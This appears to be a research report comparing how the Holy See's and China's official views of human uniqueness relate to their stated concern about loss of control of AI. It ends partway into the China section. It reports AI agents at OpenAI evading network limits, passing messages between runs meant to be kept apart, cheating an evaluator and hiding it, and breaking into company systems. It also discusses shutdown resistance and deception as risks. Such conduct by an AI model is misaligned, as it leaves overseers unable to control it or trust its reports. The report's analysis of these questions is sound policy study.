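# How elite beliefs about human uniqueness shape the way states see the risk of losing control of AI

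## The question, its terms and how it could be tested

Governments began to treat the control of advanced AI as a matter for diplomacy in 2023, when a summit at Bletchley Park in England produced a declaration on the risks of the most capable systems. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to advise its members on AI. The states involved disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI and about what a human being is. The Holy See teaches that God gives every person a soul. In official Chinese theory, which descends from Marx, labour is central to what makes people human. Many engineers think a machine could in principle copy everything in the brain.

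The question is whether a leader's view of what sets people apart from machines predicts how seriously that leader's state takes the risk of losing control of AI. The answer matters in practice because sharing test results may bring two governments closer if they differ because they have read different evidence, but may do very little if they differ because one of them thinks a machine, by its nature, can't be a threat.

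Elites here are the people who make or directly shape state policy, including leaders, ministers, legislators, senior officials, official theorists and their close advisers. A worldview, which may be religious or ideological, is a person's or institution's basic convictions about what exists, what humans are and what matters. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is matter or arises from it. Materialists can disagree about whether a machine could have a mind. Physicalists, who see the brain as a physical system like any other, usually see no barrier in principle. A Marxist can agree that mind arises from matter but hold that it does so only through social labour, in which machines do not take part in their own right.

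### Advanced AI and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, describes the leading companies' goal as AI general enough to do "anything a human can do", which is broader than this definition of AGI. The theologian Ted Peters argues in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025) that selfhood is integral to intelligence, so a machine with no self might outperform everyone and still not count as intelligent. Because performance is what matters for questions of control, both terms here refer to what a system can do and leave open whether it has any inner life.

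The most widely reviewed definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. It covers scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes an active form, in which systems behave in ways that undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Its analysis, like most official concern, is about the active form.

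Other definitions are less strict. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, counts any case in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, whether or not they can later regain control. The difference affects how to classify the events of summer 2026 at OpenAI. According to the panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around the limits on their network access, passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and cheated an evaluator, then tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the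 individual steps. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers called this the first real-world loss-of-control scenario, though the immediate consequences were limited. While it lasted, the episode came close to meeting the UN panel's definition, but it does not meet the stricter one because people stopped it.

This report uses "loss of control" in the stricter sense, to mean that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A breach that engineers contain is a warning of loss of control rather than an instance of it.

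### What the experts dispute

Scientists disagree about the size of the risk, so a state's position may reflect more than whether its officials listened to them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving overseers or surviving attempts to shut them down, and a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy them with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

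In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Events that summer made this judgement out of date. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what a system's developers or users intend), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the panel, so the two sources are not fully independent. But OpenAI, which had first understood the Hugging Face break-in as a security problem, later attributed it, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party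 impact from misaligned models*, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's reading. They argue that the breach was primarily a failure of corporate oversight, and that calling it a model alignment failure turns a question of liability into a technical mystery. Michael Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues with some arithmetic that AI would have difficulty causing human extinction. His claim is narrower, since people could lose control of AI and survive. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The first two arguments don't depend on claims about souls or consciousness. An official who is calm about the risk may simply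 have found one of them persuasive, so low concern alone is not a sign of a belief in human uniqueness.

Experiments have not settled how plausible loss of control is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make loss of control possible, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three members of the team independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Overall they rated the case "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of the odds. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. The evidence on situational awareness (whether a model can tell, for instance, that it is being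 tested) weighed slightly against models having it. All the systems reviewed date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the assessment does not cover the summer's events. Uuk and colleagues also raise a more lasting difficulty, which is that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties. Governments may therefore never get proof, and if they act without it they have to rely partly on judgement, which a worldview could influence.

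### Four claims about what machines lack

A human uniqueness claim holds that people have something machines lack or cannot have. The oldest version concerns the soul, and a second concerns consciousness. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing quotes a 1949 lecture by a Professor Jefferson, who denied that any machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian whom Peters discusses, holds that a computer has no consciousness, emotions or will of its own.

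Moral responsibility is a third candidate. Peters, following the theologian Braden Molhoek, reasons that only a self can pursue virtue. The secular version in policy debate is that people, and the firms they run, must answer for what a machine does. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the humans who develop and train it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the OpenAI agents "rogue" because the word gives the company a defence. They take the harm seriously and want investigators to examine management's decisions, so insisting on human responsibility need not make people complacent.

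The fourth claim is Marxist in origin and rests on labour and practice. It holds that people remake the world deliberately and together, and that a machine is a product of that work.

Each of the four can be a claim about a machine's nature (what it is) or its capability (what it can do). Speakers often shift from one to the other.

| What machines are said to lack | As a claim about nature | As a claim about capability |
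| --- | --- | --- |
| Soul | God has given no soul to a machine | Without a soul a machine can never reason as well as a person |
| Consciousness | A machine feels nothing | A machine that feels nothing can never plan, persuade or invent |
| Moral responsibility | A machine cannot be guilty | A machine can only ever do what some responsible person ordered |
| Labour and practice | A machine is a product of labour, not a worker | A machine can create nothing new and will always depend on people |

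Only the claims in the right-hand column bear directly on loss of control. A working machine can also refute them, whereas no performance can show that a machine has a soul. Turing knew that people move between the two kinds of claim. He collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having initiative or doing something really new. He found that people usually supported these objections only with their experience of the limited machines they had already met, and he thought the objections were often disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

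### A wrong goal without a mind

One inference from a machine's nature to its capabilities looks more defensible than the others. Peters describes the self as what sets goals and reasons about how to reach them. If that is right, and no machine has a self, then machines have no goals of their own and can hardly pursue any against their makers.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how an AI agent can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that stayed in the same location throughout training. Getting the coin and going to that location produced the same behaviour and the same success, so the training could not reveal which goal the agent had learned. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Whether or not the agent wanted anything, it had learned a goal in the only sense that matters for control,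 because its behaviour steered towards an outcome its makers had not intended and kept doing so when that outcome no longer matched the intended one.

The same reasoning applies to resisting shutdown. Suppose a far more capable system has a long task and can predict the effects of its actions. Being switched off would leave the task unfinished, so plans in which it keeps running score better. The system can choose such a plan by calculation, without fearing death. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. According to Uuk and colleagues' statement of the thesis, an agent that pursues its goals strongly enough will tend to gather resources, keep itself running and fend off interference, because these help with almost any objective. The safety report's list of dangerous capabilities follows the same logic. It defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs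 in others, and a note adds that the list's definitions are not based on any assumption about whether AI systems are conscious.

The coin agent shows that a machine's lack of a mind is not enough reason to dismiss the risk of losing control, though the agent was harmless and is not evidence that loss of control is likely. A person who believes machines have no minds may still reject the risk for other reasons, such as thinking that capable systems are a long way off or that monitoring will work. Whether elites dismiss the risk solely because they think machines lack minds is an empirical question.

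### Turing's two objections

In 1950 Turing asked whether machines could think, and the first contrary view he listed was the "theological objection": thinking is a function of the immortal soul, God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, and so no machine can think. Turing accepted no part of this but answered in theological terms. He wrote that the argument restricts the power of God, who could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, presumably one with a suitably improved brain. The same could hold for a machine. Its builders would no more usurp God's power of creating souls than parents do; they would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing admitted that this was speculation and that theological arguments did not impress him much, since people had once used biblical texts to argue against Copernicus.

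The reply is better than its teasing tone suggests, because a believer can accept everything the faith teaches about the soul and still have no reason to think there is a limit on what machines will do.

The second objection Turing considered was "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He observed that people like to think humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like it to be *necessarily* superior, because then there is no danger of man "losing his commanding position". He connected the popularity of the theological argument with this feeling, and expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who prize the power of thinking. He offered no refutation because he thought consolation would be more appropriate, and suggested that people might perhaps seek it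 in the transmigration of souls.

This was a guess about psychology, with no data behind it. It matters because it reverses the usual assumption that believing in human uniqueness makes a leader feel safe. On Turing's account, the wish to feel safe leads to the belief. A comparison of states would show the same pattern either way.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

The dismissal hypothesis is that belief in human uniqueness lowers concern, because a machine without a mind seems unable to threaten people. If so, states whose elites assert uniqueness most firmly should worry least about losing control of AI, and their officials should cite its lack of a soul or consciousness as a reason for calm. Herzfeld comes close to this pattern. According to Peters, she denies that computers have a will and does not fear a "Frankenstein scenario" in which AI drives humanity extinct.

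On the opposing protection hypothesis, belief in human uniqueness raises concern because something irreplaceable is at stake. The firmest believers should then be the most alarmed and should speak of what humanity stands to lose. Herzfeld fits this hypothesis too, since Peters adds that she is trying to protect human dignity for its own sake. But a person can be calm about AI escaping control and still be anxious about dignity, so a speech on the dignity of workers or the dangers of chatbot companions is not evidence of concern about loss of control unless the speaker links the two. Counting such speeches without that link would make the protection hypothesis look stronger than it is.

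The interest explanation holds that a state's position follows from its place in the AI race, its industry and its domestic politics, and that worldview affects only how the state words that position. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, Bengio said that the companies building the most powerful systems admit to catastrophic risks and say they are locked in a race. Governments that host such companies, or want to, may face the same competitive pressure. This explanation is hard to test because it can fit opposite positions. A leading state might play the risk down to protect its firms, or play it up to preserve its lead. To be testable, the explanation must predict that a state's position will change when its interests change, and will stay the same when only its official worldview changes.

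There are too few states for statistical analysis, and most of them differ in religion, wealth and technical strength all at once. It is more informative to compare a country before and after it replaced its official worldview, if it otherwise stayed much the same, or to compare people of the same faith and nationality who reach opposite conclusions. Dates matter too, because statements made before and after July 2026 were based on different evidence. The best evidence within a text is how officials use the claim that humans are unique. The claim may be a cause of their view of the risk if they argue from it, but probably is not if they mention it in a preamble and then reason from competitiveness.

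### A scale for states, and the limits of official texts

A risk belief is a person's or state's view of how likely loss of control is and how serious it would be. Nobody can observe a state's belief directly, but its public statements and actions fall roughly into four steps.

| Step | What places a state there | What is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | No official text raises the possibility that AI could escape human control | – |
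| Names it | An official text includes loss of control among the risks of AI | General calls for safe or trustworthy AI |
| Calls it grave | A leader or an official body describes it as catastrophic, or as a threat to humanity | Grave warnings about misuse, weapons or jobs |
| Acts on it | The state spends money on the problem or imposes binding rules that address it | General AI budgets, or an inquiry into one company |

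The governments behind the Bletchley Declaration reached at least the second step, since Bengio and colleagues report that the document covers "issues of control". The European Union is an example of the fourth. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Uuk and colleagues note, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that must be assessed. Signing the code is voluntary, but it sets out how companies can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A state can also skip a step by funding research without using strong language. An expert report does not show that any state has reached a step. China, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom all nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

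The scale measures public positions, which are imperfect evidence of private beliefs. Committees draft official texts and bargain over the wording. Anyone writing a papal encyclical or an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, is also writing for an audience. A government may warn of catastrophe hoping to slow a rival, or keep quiet to avoid frightening investors. Silence can also mean that officials don't believe the risk is real, that the work is secret, or that nobody senior has thought about the matter. Motives of the kind Turing suspected are even harder to find in print, and he remarked that people seldom express the "heads in the sand" argument openly.

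Spending and binding rules are better evidence of conviction than speeches, because they require a state to give something up, though a state may fund safety research for prestige. A statement that goes against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. Anonymous surveys are a better guide to private belief than any communiqué, but the officials who answer them may not be the ones who make the decisions.

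## The Holy See: a doctrine of human uniqueness and a call for restraint

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, with its own diplomats and a permanent observer at the UN. It teaches human uniqueness as settled doctrine and has no AI industry to protect. If belief in the soul makes leaders more or less worried about losing control of AI, the effect should be easier to see here than in a country with commercial interests in AI.

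The Holy See's fullest statement on AI is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV and so among the most authoritative teaching documents a pope can issue. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. *Rerum Novarum* addressed factory workers and the new poverty that came with industry. By choosing its anniversary, Leo XIV presented AI as a social question of the same kind, which partly explains the dangers he looks for.

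### What Leo thinks a machine is

Leo's argument starts with human dignity, which he grounds in paragraphs 50 to 53 in the belief that God made people in his image. He calls this dignity ontological, meaning that people have it because they are human, regardless of their abilities. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier Vatican document, says that an unborn child, an unconscious person and a suffering old person all have it in full. A machine able to outperform everyone would therefore take nothing from human dignity. Turing suspected that people hold on to the idea of the soul because they want to be necessarily superior thinkers. The Catholic account of dignity doesn't require that superiority, so a pope can concede a great deal about what machines will do.

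*Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, by the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, reproduces the two central paragraphs, 98 and 99, in full. In paragraph 98, Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and concedes that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. He writes that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they "build" them, because they set up a framework in which the intelligence "grows" and do not design every detail. This is a fair description of how companies train AI models. It is also one of the main reasons researchers worry about control, because developers cannot simply look up goals they did not write into a system, as in the case of the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location. Leo takes this limited understanding as a reason for more scientific research and for moral and spiritual discernment, but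 he does not ask what such a system might do that nobody intended.

In paragraph 99, Leo writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence, and he grants that they often surpass people in speed and computational capacity. But he says they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. They "do not understand what they produce", he writes, and what developers call learning is a form of statistical adaptation without inner growth.

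Nearly all of this is about a machine's nature. Even the remark about understanding is about inner life, because Leo attributes the lack to a missing "affective, relational and spiritual perspective". Without that explanation, it could be read as a claim about capability, since a system that understood nothing might be expected to fail at hard problems. He sets no limit in the paragraph on how well a machine will plan, persuade or invent. Haggstrom finds paragraph 99 in tension with paragraph 98, though perhaps not in full contradiction. The tension mostly disappears if paragraph 98 is about how little anyone knows of these systems' capabilities and paragraph 99 is about their nature.

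### "Disarming" AI

Leo asks for a slower pace in paragraph 106 and explains why in the next. There he discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend, and writes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a ...". Those who control AI, he argues, will impose their own moral vision and build it invisibly into everyone's lives. He wants open debate about the ethics that companies give their systems, and a politics able to slow things down so that communities can still take part.

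This criticism of alignment is very different from that of safety researchers, who fear that alignment will fail and that a capable system will pursue something its makers never wanted. Leo's concern would remain even if alignment worked perfectly, because the machine would still obey the people who own it.

In paragraph 110 he calls for AI to be "disarmed". The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, quotes his explanation in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*: disarming AI "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity". Leo XIV (2026) gave a fuller account at the launch, in *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, in which the domination is something people do with AI. He compared the task to nuclear disarmament, and nuclear weapons are dangerous because of the governments that hold them. He also said that AI must be freed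 from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death", which implies that someone is using it. Without this fuller account, the words PauseAI quotes could also describe machines that escape and take over.

Paragraphs 115 to 117 discuss transhumanism, the belief that technology should take people beyond their biological limits, and in paragraph 126 Leo insists that humanity must never be replaced. These passages seem to be aimed at people who would welcome a successor to humanity. A successor might also arrive against everyone's wishes, but Leo isn't addressing that possibility here.

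Leo comes closest to discussing loss of control when he writes and speaks about war. The encyclical opposes leaving lethal decisions to machines, and in his launch address he said he had heard troubling reports of autonomous weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". Such weapons would be out of human control, but he objects to armed forces fielding systems they cannot supervise. He does not suggest that the weapons would work against the forces that deploy them. When he turns to power in general, his concern is again with people, especially the few companies that own the technology and the governments and firms racing for "geopolitical or commercial dominance".

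Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, reports that the document does not explicitly mention AGI or catastrophic risk, and Haggstrom notes that it does not discuss a misaligned superintelligence. Leo locates the danger in the people who hold power over AI and does not really consider a system that acts against the intentions of all of them.

### The same doctrine with a different view of the risk

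Sixteen months earlier, the Vatican had addressed the subject that Leo left out. Its departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote *Antiqua et Nova*, which Pope Francis approved in January 2025. Like Leo, the document holds that AI performs tasks but does not think, that only a human can be a moral agent, and that AI is a product of human intelligence and should not be seen as an artificial form of it. This last claim is close to the view in Chinese Party theory that a machine is a product of human labour.

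Yet the two departments discuss AGI and superintelligence by name, and report the fear that these could one day "eclipse the human person". In a footnote they add that a future AGI, even if it appeared truly intelligent, "would still remain functional in nature". They allow that AGI may be possible and deny only that it would have a mind like ours, a claim about its nature that sets no limit on its capabilities.

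*Antiqua et Nova* addresses control directly in paragraph 45. It first says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", which the coin agent shows to be untrue in at least some cases. But the next sentence concedes that as models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". So although the document holds that machines have no goals except ours, it does not conclude that we will keep control of them.

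In paragraph 101, in the part of the note on warfare, the departments write that it is a small step from machines that kill autonomously to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They add that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk" from technology that could act in ways that threaten humanity's survival, and that this danger "demands serious attention". In paragraph 102, they call the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions a more immediate and pressing concern. In paragraph 104, they write that humanity is increasingly ceding control of the world's resources to machines, which resembles the passive form of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe.

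*Antiqua et Nova* sometimes blurs the distinction between nature and capability. It describes AI as confined to a "logical-mathematical framework, which imposes inherent limitations", and says that human thought by its nature cannot be programmed. Either remark could be read as a claim that machines will always fall short. But the qualities it denies to machines are mostly wisdom, empathy and real relationships, and a system could escape control without any of these.

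The comparison bears on Haggstrom's explanation for the gap in the encyclical, which applies the dismissal hypothesis to a single text. He finds the "best clue" in paragraph 99. He reasons that someone who believes AI only imitates intelligence could easily assume that it can never challenge humanity's place at the top. He thinks the pope is mistaken but coherent, because someone who believes in immortal souls has a reason to think that a brain is more than its particles.

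Haggstrom's guess is reasonable, but the earlier note counts against it. That note denies that machines think just as firmly as Leo does, yet it discusses AGI, diminishing control and existential risk. The doctrine stayed the same, so it alone cannot explain why the treatment of the risk changed. The change could be due to the new pope, or to the difference between a social encyclical and a note on the nature of intelligence. Leo or his advisers may still have made the leap Haggstrom suspects, but paragraph 99 does not contain it.

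Haggstrom cites two short analyses which conclude that AI very probably generated large parts of the encyclical, and that the model used was most likely Anthropic's Claude. If the analyses are right, small differences in phrasing are poor evidence of the pope's convictions, although he signed the text and is responsible for it.

### An appeal to the pope, and his adviser's argument

Catholics who share the doctrine have also drawn the opposite conclusion from it. In September 2025 the Vatican sponsored a World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which included a round table on AI, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal addressed to Leo, asks for far more than the encyclical later did. The signatories want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that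 developers will do it safely and controllably, and the public has clearly consented. They call building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable and want the law to prohibit it. They also ask for a binding treaty and an oversight institution with enforcement powers.

The appeal is not a Holy See document. Its signatories describe themselves as "an independent roundtable" of people from many nations and faiths. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among its drafters. Hosting the group shows that the Vatican was willing to hear the case about superintelligence, but not that the pope accepted it, and the encyclical suggests that he did not adopt it.

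The group's scientific coordinator, Paolo Benanti, is a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI. His article *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* gives the appeal's demands a theological foundation. For a believer, he writes, human intelligence is distinct and sacred because wisdom, moral reasoning and the orientation toward truth are qualities of the soul, and no algorithm can possess "the breath of life". Machines must therefore serve people, he argues, and never become their master. He concludes that building systems nobody can control is unacceptable, and that the development of superintelligence must wait for oversight, scientific consensus and public consent. He accepts that machines may reach the functional benchmarks of AGI but doubts that computation could ever produce subjective experience.

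Benanti's article is a nearly pure example of the protection hypothesis. He gives human uniqueness as a reason why uncontrollable machines are dangerous. One reader commented beneath the article that even if humans have souls and AIs do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so we can't infer from the difference what AI will be unable to do. This is a sound warning against using human uniqueness to infer limits on AI, though Benanti himself had set no limit on what machines could do.

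The theology's contribution is harder to judge. His conditions for superintelligence follow the appeal closely, in places almost word for word, and he drafted the appeal with Bengio and Hinton, whose case for caution does not depend on claims about the soul. He may have reached his conclusion by listening to computer scientists and then explained it in terms that Catholics share. His article shows that the doctrine is compatible with alarm about superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that the doctrine produced the alarm.

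### At the UN, and after the summer of 2026

The Holy See's diplomacy in 2026 stayed close to the encyclical's concerns. In February it told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the weaponisation of AI was a chief driver of a moral crisis that had brought humanity to "a critical juncture", Crux reported. On 19 June its delegation in New York took part in the first dialogue with the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The delegation welcomed the panel's work and called rigorous assessment of AI's risks "an act of responsibility" (Holy See, 2026). It said that laws and safeguards were falling further behind the technology, and insisted that every system reflects the priorities of the people who design, finance and use it. It did not mention that a system might depart from those priorities.

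In July Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer in Geneva, marked the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance by calling for robust governance that promotes human dignity and ensures accountability (de Carvalho, 2026, *Holy See*). A day later a papal message reached AI for Good, the UN telecommunications agency's summit. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) named two troubling things that had moved him to write the encyclical: the misuse of algorithms and "the loss of human agency in critical areas". The message refers back to the launch address, where Leo's examples were weapons, and algorithms that block access to healthcare, jobs and security. In such cases people have lost their say because an institution handed the decision to a machine, not because the machine escaped human control.

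These statements all came before the UN panel announced its findings about the summer's events at OpenAI. Leo's speeches in August mostly continued as before, though his view of the risk might have shifted after the announcement if it depended on evidence. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination. A few days later he told a group of administrative scientists that people were entrusting decisions about human life to machines. *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments* (Hale, 2026) reports that he also asked in that address whether humanity risked becoming "victim of its own inventions". This broader fear could include loss of control but does not single it out.

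Coverage became more dramatic in September, but the dangers listed in The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) were autonomous warfare and unbridled automation. When a wider public argument broke out about pausing AI, Wysocki (2026) pointed out in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before. The most direct evidence comes from a press conference on 28 September, on his flight home from France. According to Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*, the pope said that he was not "in panic mode" but that "we can't just sit back". By then Leo was willing to speak about catastrophe, and he expressed moderate concern, whereas the dismissal hypothesis predicts indifference and the protection hypothesis predicts alarm.

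### Whether the Vatican was right to set existential risk aside

Many Americans responded to the encyclical, including Vice-President JD Vance and the investor Peter Thiel. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, praised Leo for the omission that Haggstrom criticises. In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, he argues that defence strategists, technology executives and wealthy foundations have fixed American debate on a hypothetical rogue AI. In his view, this "science fiction" has drawn lawmakers' limited attention away from existing harms such as biased algorithms, intellectual property theft and disrupted jobs. He argues that people experience AI as a gradual loss of agency, when a system they cannot question decides on their credit or medical care. Jensen thinks Leo correctly identified the immediate threat as a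 "culture of power", not "a sentient supercomputer".

Part of this is persuasive, because the harms are real and a pope has good reason to speak for the people who suffer them. But the argument depends on the word "sentient", and people can lose control of a machine that has no inner life. Jensen also proposes that the government pay for better tests of how AI models behave in the real world, which would help with both kinds of danger and so weakens his argument about attention. And the breach at OpenAI, though contained, has made "science fiction" a poor description of AI agents that act against their developers' intentions.

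Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, ran an opposing review, *What the Pope got wrong*. The review agrees with much of what Leo wrote about the race between companies, autonomous weapons and surveillance, but finds the text "woefully dated", at times like an AI ethics paper from 2022. It argues that Leo does not take seriously what the companies say they are building. His remedy for lost jobs is retraining, which the review says suits modest unemployment but not the replacement of most workers. It also faults him for discussing neither AGI nor the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it, and adds that the Vatican had done better before, in *Antiqua et Nova* and through Benanti.

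A reader of the review replied that nobody knows whether AI progress will continue at its present rate, and that warnings many people find hyperbolic could backfire. That is a respectable reason for a pope to be cautious about forecasts. But it doesn't fully excuse Leo for not mentioning the possibility that people will fail to control AI systems, because he himself wrote that they are developing remarkably fast and that nobody fully understands them.

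The disagreement is often smaller in practice than in theory. PauseAI, which fears catastrophe, welcomed the encyclical because Leo wants politics to slow AI down. Jensen, who thinks talk of catastrophe is a distraction, also welcomed it. People with opposite beliefs about loss of control can therefore support the same call for restraint, and the call alone is little evidence of what the person making it believes.

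### Where the Holy See stands on the scale

The Holy See is clearly past silence, and the second step, "names it", fits it best, though a generous reader could defend the third. *Antiqua et Nova*, written by two official bodies and approved by a pope, says that human control over AI may diminish. The case for the third step rests on its passage about existential risk, which speaks of a threat to humanity and asks for serious attention. But the passage attributes the fear to unnamed researchers, ties it to weapons and immediately ranks misuse above it. Leo has not strengthened the language since.

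The fourth step is largely out of the Holy See's reach. Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* points out that the Vatican cannot regulate AI, write safety standards or force companies to disclose how their systems work, though it can persuade people and bring them together. The encyclical prompted an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*.

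The Holy See builds no AI, so it would lose almost nothing if the whole world slowed AI development. Its call for restraint is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than the same call from Washington or Beijing would be. But having no AI industry also rules out one explanation for Leo's silence about loss of control. A government with such an industry might keep quiet about the risk to protect its companies.

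## China: Marxist theory on machine minds and official warnings about control

Unlike the Holy See, China has large AI companies, a technological rivalry with the United States and the power to pass binding laws. Its official worldview is also atheist, so the Communist Party's theorists say that labour, rather than a soul, sets people apart from machines. It is less clear whether this idea affects what Chinese officials say about losing control of AI.

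Chinese texts on AI vary widely in authority. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state, speaks for the leadership. *Qiushi* is the journal of the Party's Central Committee, and an essay in it carries more weight than a commentary on its website. Scholars who write in Party journals usually speak for themselves, but their views still matter. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, much of Chinese policy takes shape in a "world of ideas" rather than coming down from Xi. The phrase is borrowed from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

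### AI as objectified labour

Yang Jianlei, a professor of computing at Beihang University in Beijing, set out the Marxist argument in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?"), published in June 2026 in *Hongqi Wengao*, a companion journal to *Qiushi*. Yang (2026) starts with how the technology works, describing a large model as a statistical system with algorithms as its engine, computing power as its base and data as its raw material. The model compresses huge amounts of data, extracts regularities and uses them to make predictions about new situations.

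Yang then applies Marx's account of production, calling AI "objectified labour", Marx's term for work that people have already done and that now exists in a product, as a loom embodies the work of the people who built it. On this view, AI is a new tool of production, however ingenious its algorithms or large its computing clusters. Marxists treat a society's tools as a measure of how far its production has developed. AI simulates intelligent behaviour, but Yang denies that this makes it alive, because it has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility.

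Nearly all of this is about a machine's nature rather than its capabilities, which Yang rates highly. Yang accepts that AI recognizes patterns far better than humans do and shows the first signs of being able to make scientific discoveries. In this account, machines have already developed from tools that passively carry out orders into agents that perceive, decide and cooperate. That makes the argument less reassuring than it looks, because an agent that makes decisions can make ones its owner did not intend, whatever its place in the theory of production. Yang does not discuss that possibility.

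The article comes closest to the dismissal hypothesis near the beginning. Yang writes that people who don't understand the technology either panic that machines will replace them or trust blindly that algorithms can solve everything, and that both reactions could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang does use AI's nature as a reason for calm here, but the fear is about people's work and status, not about AI escaping control. Yang still wants the state to set up technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

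Most of the article is about industrial policy. Yang wants China to make its own advanced chips, make full use of its power grid and put AI into its factories. A recurring phrase, *zizhu kekong* ("self-reliant and controllable"), refers to technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. Many uses of the word "controllable" in Chinese policy texts have nothing to do with losing control of AI.

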